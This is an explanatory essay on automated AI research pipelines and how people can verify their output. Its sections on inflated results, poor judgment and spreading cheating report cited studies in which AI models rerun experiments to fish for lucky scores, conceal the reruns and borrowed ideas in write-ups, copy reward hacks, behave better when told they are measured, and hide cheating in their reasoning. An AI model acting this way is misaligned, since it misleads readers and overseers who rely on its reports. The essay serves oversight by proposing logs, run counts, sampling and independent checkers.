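Each paper came with a form on which its authors rated AI's share of the work, from almost entirely human to almost entirely AI, in four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analyzing the data, and writing. They were also asked to describe any limitations they had noticed in the AI. According to the forms, AI generally did more of the analysis and writing than of the choice of hypothesis, so the central question of a paper with an "AI first author" often came partly from a person.

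A single grade would have hidden that difference. But the human coauthors filled in the forms themselves, and none of the four stages covered checking, which Tian and Narayanan's scheme grades separately.

Readers of an accepted paper also learn little about the attempts that failed. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet*, built a pipeline of six AI agents, each handling a stage of research, and tried to produce four machine-learning papers. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth was accepted at Agents4Science, but someone who read only that paper would not know about the other three. Recurring problems included agents drifting from the planned method when it became hard to carry out and losing track of earlier decisions in long projects.

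### Inflated results

More demanding tests followed in 2026. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, summarize one in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a technique for improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared their techniques with SDPO, a recent method from human researchers in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access.

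On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also slowed training. At similar training times, it achieved 15% of the gain, apparently by copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

Fable 5 and Sol both reran nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a good score. Suppose a technique does nothing and chance alone moves the score by a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will still show a gain of about 1.5 points on average. The transcripts show that both models recognized this problem and went ahead. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the trained model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the metrics, and Sol's write-up omitted them.

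Both write-ups also described the new techniques in detail, although the techniques did very little. They barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Few sentences were false, which makes this kind of exaggeration hard for a referee to catch.

GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, scored higher. It searched the starting code for "SDPO" and built its method on a partial version of SDPO, but never mentioned SDPO. In the sphere-packing dispute, outsiders couldn't tell whether Astra had used Miller's paper, but here Epoch had the logs, so there is little doubt about where the method came from.

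Epoch compared the models with only one human innovation, and its main results concern models that were no longer the newest when it published. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the strongest public ones, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Competent engineering, poor judgment

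Kirgis and colleagues tested judgment more directly. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data a model receives has changed. The agents had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and additional computing power for experiments.

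The graders gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents handled the engineering well: they debugged rented processors, ran hundreds of experiments and provided code to reproduce every result. Their first ideas resembled the original authors' ideas, but they dropped the ambitious ones after quick tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned roughly 40 hours of exploration and stopped after five. The other tried a few ways to detect changed data, failed, and concluded that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

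Automated reviewers found many of the same faults as the human graders. In fifteen rounds, the agents' built-in reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have redesigned the experiments. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside AI reviewer and cited its favorable verdict in their final reports. A pipeline can therefore include a competent reviewer and still publish bad work if nobody has to act on the reviews.

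Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents hid or misrepresented results in the final papers. Subagents, which handled parts of the work, misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case because it was instructed to double-check them. Epoch's test may have turned out differently because Epoch gave its agents a score to beat, and rerunning the training was an easy way to raise it.

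Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written both. Some of the study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same problems, so the choice of model and software probably doesn't explain them.

Automated researchers look much better when a benchmark can measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in language models, such as deception. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers and held up on a benchmark that the agents hadn't optimized for. The human researchers had at most eight hours each, so this was an easier comparison than Epoch's. But the held-out benchmark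 gave readers a reason to believe the result without trusting the agents' account.

### Cheating that spreads

A large pipeline has many agents that read one another's work, so one agent's bad habit can spread to the others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task properly. In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' code.

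Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat also cheated. The rejected code still showed them how to pass the test. Honest warnings worked well if they came early. After a teammate's warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record had no labels, compared with 82% when the cheat was already marked as accepted.

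Results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted, but most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model that readily copied such cheats. Every task was a programming problem with a flaw that Vaid had deliberately left in, so the percentages don't apply to research papers.

But the mechanism could easily carry over. If agents in an economics pipeline share a folder of finished papers, and the automated reviewer has passed one that tried twenty statistical models and reported the best, later agents may treat that paper as an example of what gets accepted. Vaid found that earlier exposure to a cheat made little difference when a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes. Of these agents, 39% cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of those whose predecessors hadn't seen a cheat. A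 simple precaution, then, is to start each project with fresh agents and without the folder, which might prevent some of the copying.

### Too much to check

Scientists already report that checking is holding them up. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the US and UK, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers also reported substantial demand for ways to verify AI output. The time savings are the scientists' own estimates, and most of the study's authors work for Google, which sells AI. But Google has little reason to exaggerate the backlog. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

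Some of this checking is new work. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* cites an analysis in which AI takes over some research tasks but creates others, such as verification, and may leave researchers with more work overall. It is hard to tell how much checking researchers do. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that 1,819 scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests. They may have checked other answers in the laboratory or against a textbook, which the chat logs wouldn't show.

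If carefully checking one result takes a working week, checking 500 would take one person about ten years. The obvious alternative is to check a sample.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose people check 60 of the 500 results, chosen at random, and find nothing wrong. If a fraction *p* of all the results is wrong, the chance of such a clean sample is about (1 − p)^60. At 95% confidence, the highest error rate that the sample can't rule out is the one that makes this chance 5%:

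(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The error rate could therefore still be nearly 5%, or about 24 of the 500 results, though an exact calculation for a batch this size gives 22. To rule out five or more wrong results with the same confidence, people would have to check 225 results.

This assumes that the checkers notice every error. If they catch only 80%, the error rate could be about 6%, or 30 results. Adding some known errors to the sample and counting how many the checkers find would show roughly how good they are.

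A sample is a poor safeguard against errors that are rare but serious. Suppose one of the 500 results is a drug dose that would kill patients. A sample of 60 has only a 12% chance of including it. It would be better to check every result that could do serious harm and sample the rest. If 40 of the 500 concern doses, checking all of them leaves time for only 20 of the other 460. Even if those 20 are all correct, roughly 60 of the 460 could still be wrong. That is probably a good trade if errors in the others would be harmless, but a person rather than the pipeline should decide which results could do harm.

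Sampling also fails if the system can tell which results people will check. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a quick experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, found that Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. With one added line stating that the environment measured agents' behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The experiment covered a single artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if a pipeline made errors in 7% of the results people checked and 34% of the rest, people would find about four errors in their 60 results and estimate 35 in the whole batch, which would actually contain about 154. They should therefore choose the sample only after the system has finished and can no longer change anything.

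When agents copy from one another, their errors cluster. A random sample of the whole batch is still valid, but 60 results from one team of agents may not be representative of the other teams. If a sample contains an error, the checkers should also look at the work of every agent that could have seen it.

### Who answers for each stage

People can learn from a sample how often a pipeline goes wrong, but not who should fix it. No one can honestly vouch for 500 papers they haven't read, but a person can take responsibility for a stage of the process, such as setting the rules for choosing data or deciding how the system counts its experiments.

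| Stage | What the named person answers for | A failure that person should have caught |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The idea is worth testing, and earlier work gets credit | Astra built on SDPO without mentioning it |
| Experiment | The data and tests could settle the question | The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study dropped good ideas after tiny tests |
| Analysis | The count of runs includes every rerun | Sol and Fable 5 reran training until chance improved the score |
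| Write-up | The claims are no stronger than the evidence | Both models oversold techniques that did very little |
| Review | Somebody acts on serious criticism | Agents answered fifteen rounds of bad reviews with caveats |
| Release | Readers learn how many attempts failed | Trehan and Chopra's accepted paper was one of four attempts (they disclosed this) |

Vaid's experiments show why it matters that the responsible person can make changes. Many honest agents reported the faulty test, but nobody fixed it, so it remained a temptation to the others. In a real pipeline, one report to the person in charge of the tests could have ended the problem. Each named person should examine their stage and be able to stop the pipeline, to avoid becoming what López-Corona calls a "ceremonial human". One person should also be responsible for the whole pipeline, since errors can arise in the handover between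 stages.

**Saved logs** would have exposed the most problems in these studies, and in Epoch's case they did. The write-ups hid the reruns and the borrowed ideas, but the transcripts showed both. The pipeline shouldn't be able to edit its own logs, and somebody has to read them. Logs are a better record of actions than of motives, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced it. Vaid mentions earlier research in which models penalized for cheating learned to write reasoning that hid it.

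**Reporting failures** would have put Sol's and Fable 5's best scores in context. The simplest method is to have the software number every run when it starts, and to print the total in the paper so that the best of 40 runs can't be presented as if it were the only one. Reporting failures wouldn't have exposed Vaid's cheats, because the system recorded them as successes.

**Independent checkers** would have caught most of Vaid's cheats. The automated test accepted them, but an AI reviewer that read the code rejected nearly all. AI checkers are improving quickly. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured the share of errors they find in economics papers. The first reasoning models found around 30%. About eighteen months later, by February 2026, the best models found about five in six, and in July one found 99%. In a batch of 500 papers with 24 wrong, checkers with those rates would miss about 17,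 four and usually none. But the 99% is for papers with a single error of a kind already on the researchers' list. The checkers miss more when a paper has several errors, and their stated confidence is too unreliable for deciding when a person needs to look.

Using a second AI system doesn't guarantee independence either. Two checkers that each miss 10% of errors will together miss only 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 10% if they miss the same errors. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* cites a study in which the errors of leading models from four companies had correlations above 0.8 in chemistry and physics, so two such models would probably miss many of the same errors. People who hire a checker should make sure that it uses different methods, such as collecting new data or rewriting the analysis from scratch, and that the pipeline's owner doesn't pay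 more for a favorable verdict.

**Rewards for finding errors** give people a reason to do this work. The ERROR program, which researchers at the University of Bern helped start in 2024, pays reviewers to look for mistakes in influential papers, with a bonus for any they find. A company that releases 500 AI-generated results could set aside money for the same purpose. A bounty on Epoch's two write-ups would probably have led someone to repeat the training and notice that the gains disappeared. It would have helped less with the papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study, whose main fault was that they weren't worth writing. Bounties also attract false reports, which AI can generate as easily as papers, so it makes sense to pay only for confirmed errors and pay more for serious ones.

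### Does human research have a better guarantee?

A defender of automated research could fairly reply that hardly any human research meets these standards. Scientists also rerun analyses until something works, leave failures unpublished and oversell their results. In 2015, a large collaboration of psychologists published its attempts to repeat 100 studies. Ninety-seven percent of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repetitions did.

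Peer review is also far from strict. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS twice had two committees judge the same papers independently. According to a summary by Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. Nobody took this as a reason to stop doing machine-learning research. On this view, it is unfair to demand a guarantee for every paper an AI pipeline produces, since university departments have never given one for their own papers.

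That argument is right about the standard. A pipeline should be judged by whether its papers are wrong more often, or more harmfully, than the human papers people would otherwise rely on, so anyone who samples 60 AI-generated papers should ideally check 60 human ones the same way. But the same safeguards may not be enough. A thousand papers from one pipeline may all share the same flaw, whereas a thousand human papers come from hundreds of groups with different habits, and a careless group spoils only its own work. Colleagues with doubts can also ask a human author, who usually remembers what they did and has a reputation to lose.

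On the other hand, an AI pipeline can be much easier to inspect. It can record every experiment, including the embarrassing ones, and its owner can run it again for the price of the computing. Fable 5 wrote down that it was rerunning an analysis to get a better number. A scientist doing the same would be unlikely to record that reason. If the owner keeps the logs private, readers lose this advantage, and they also have no author who remembers doing the work.
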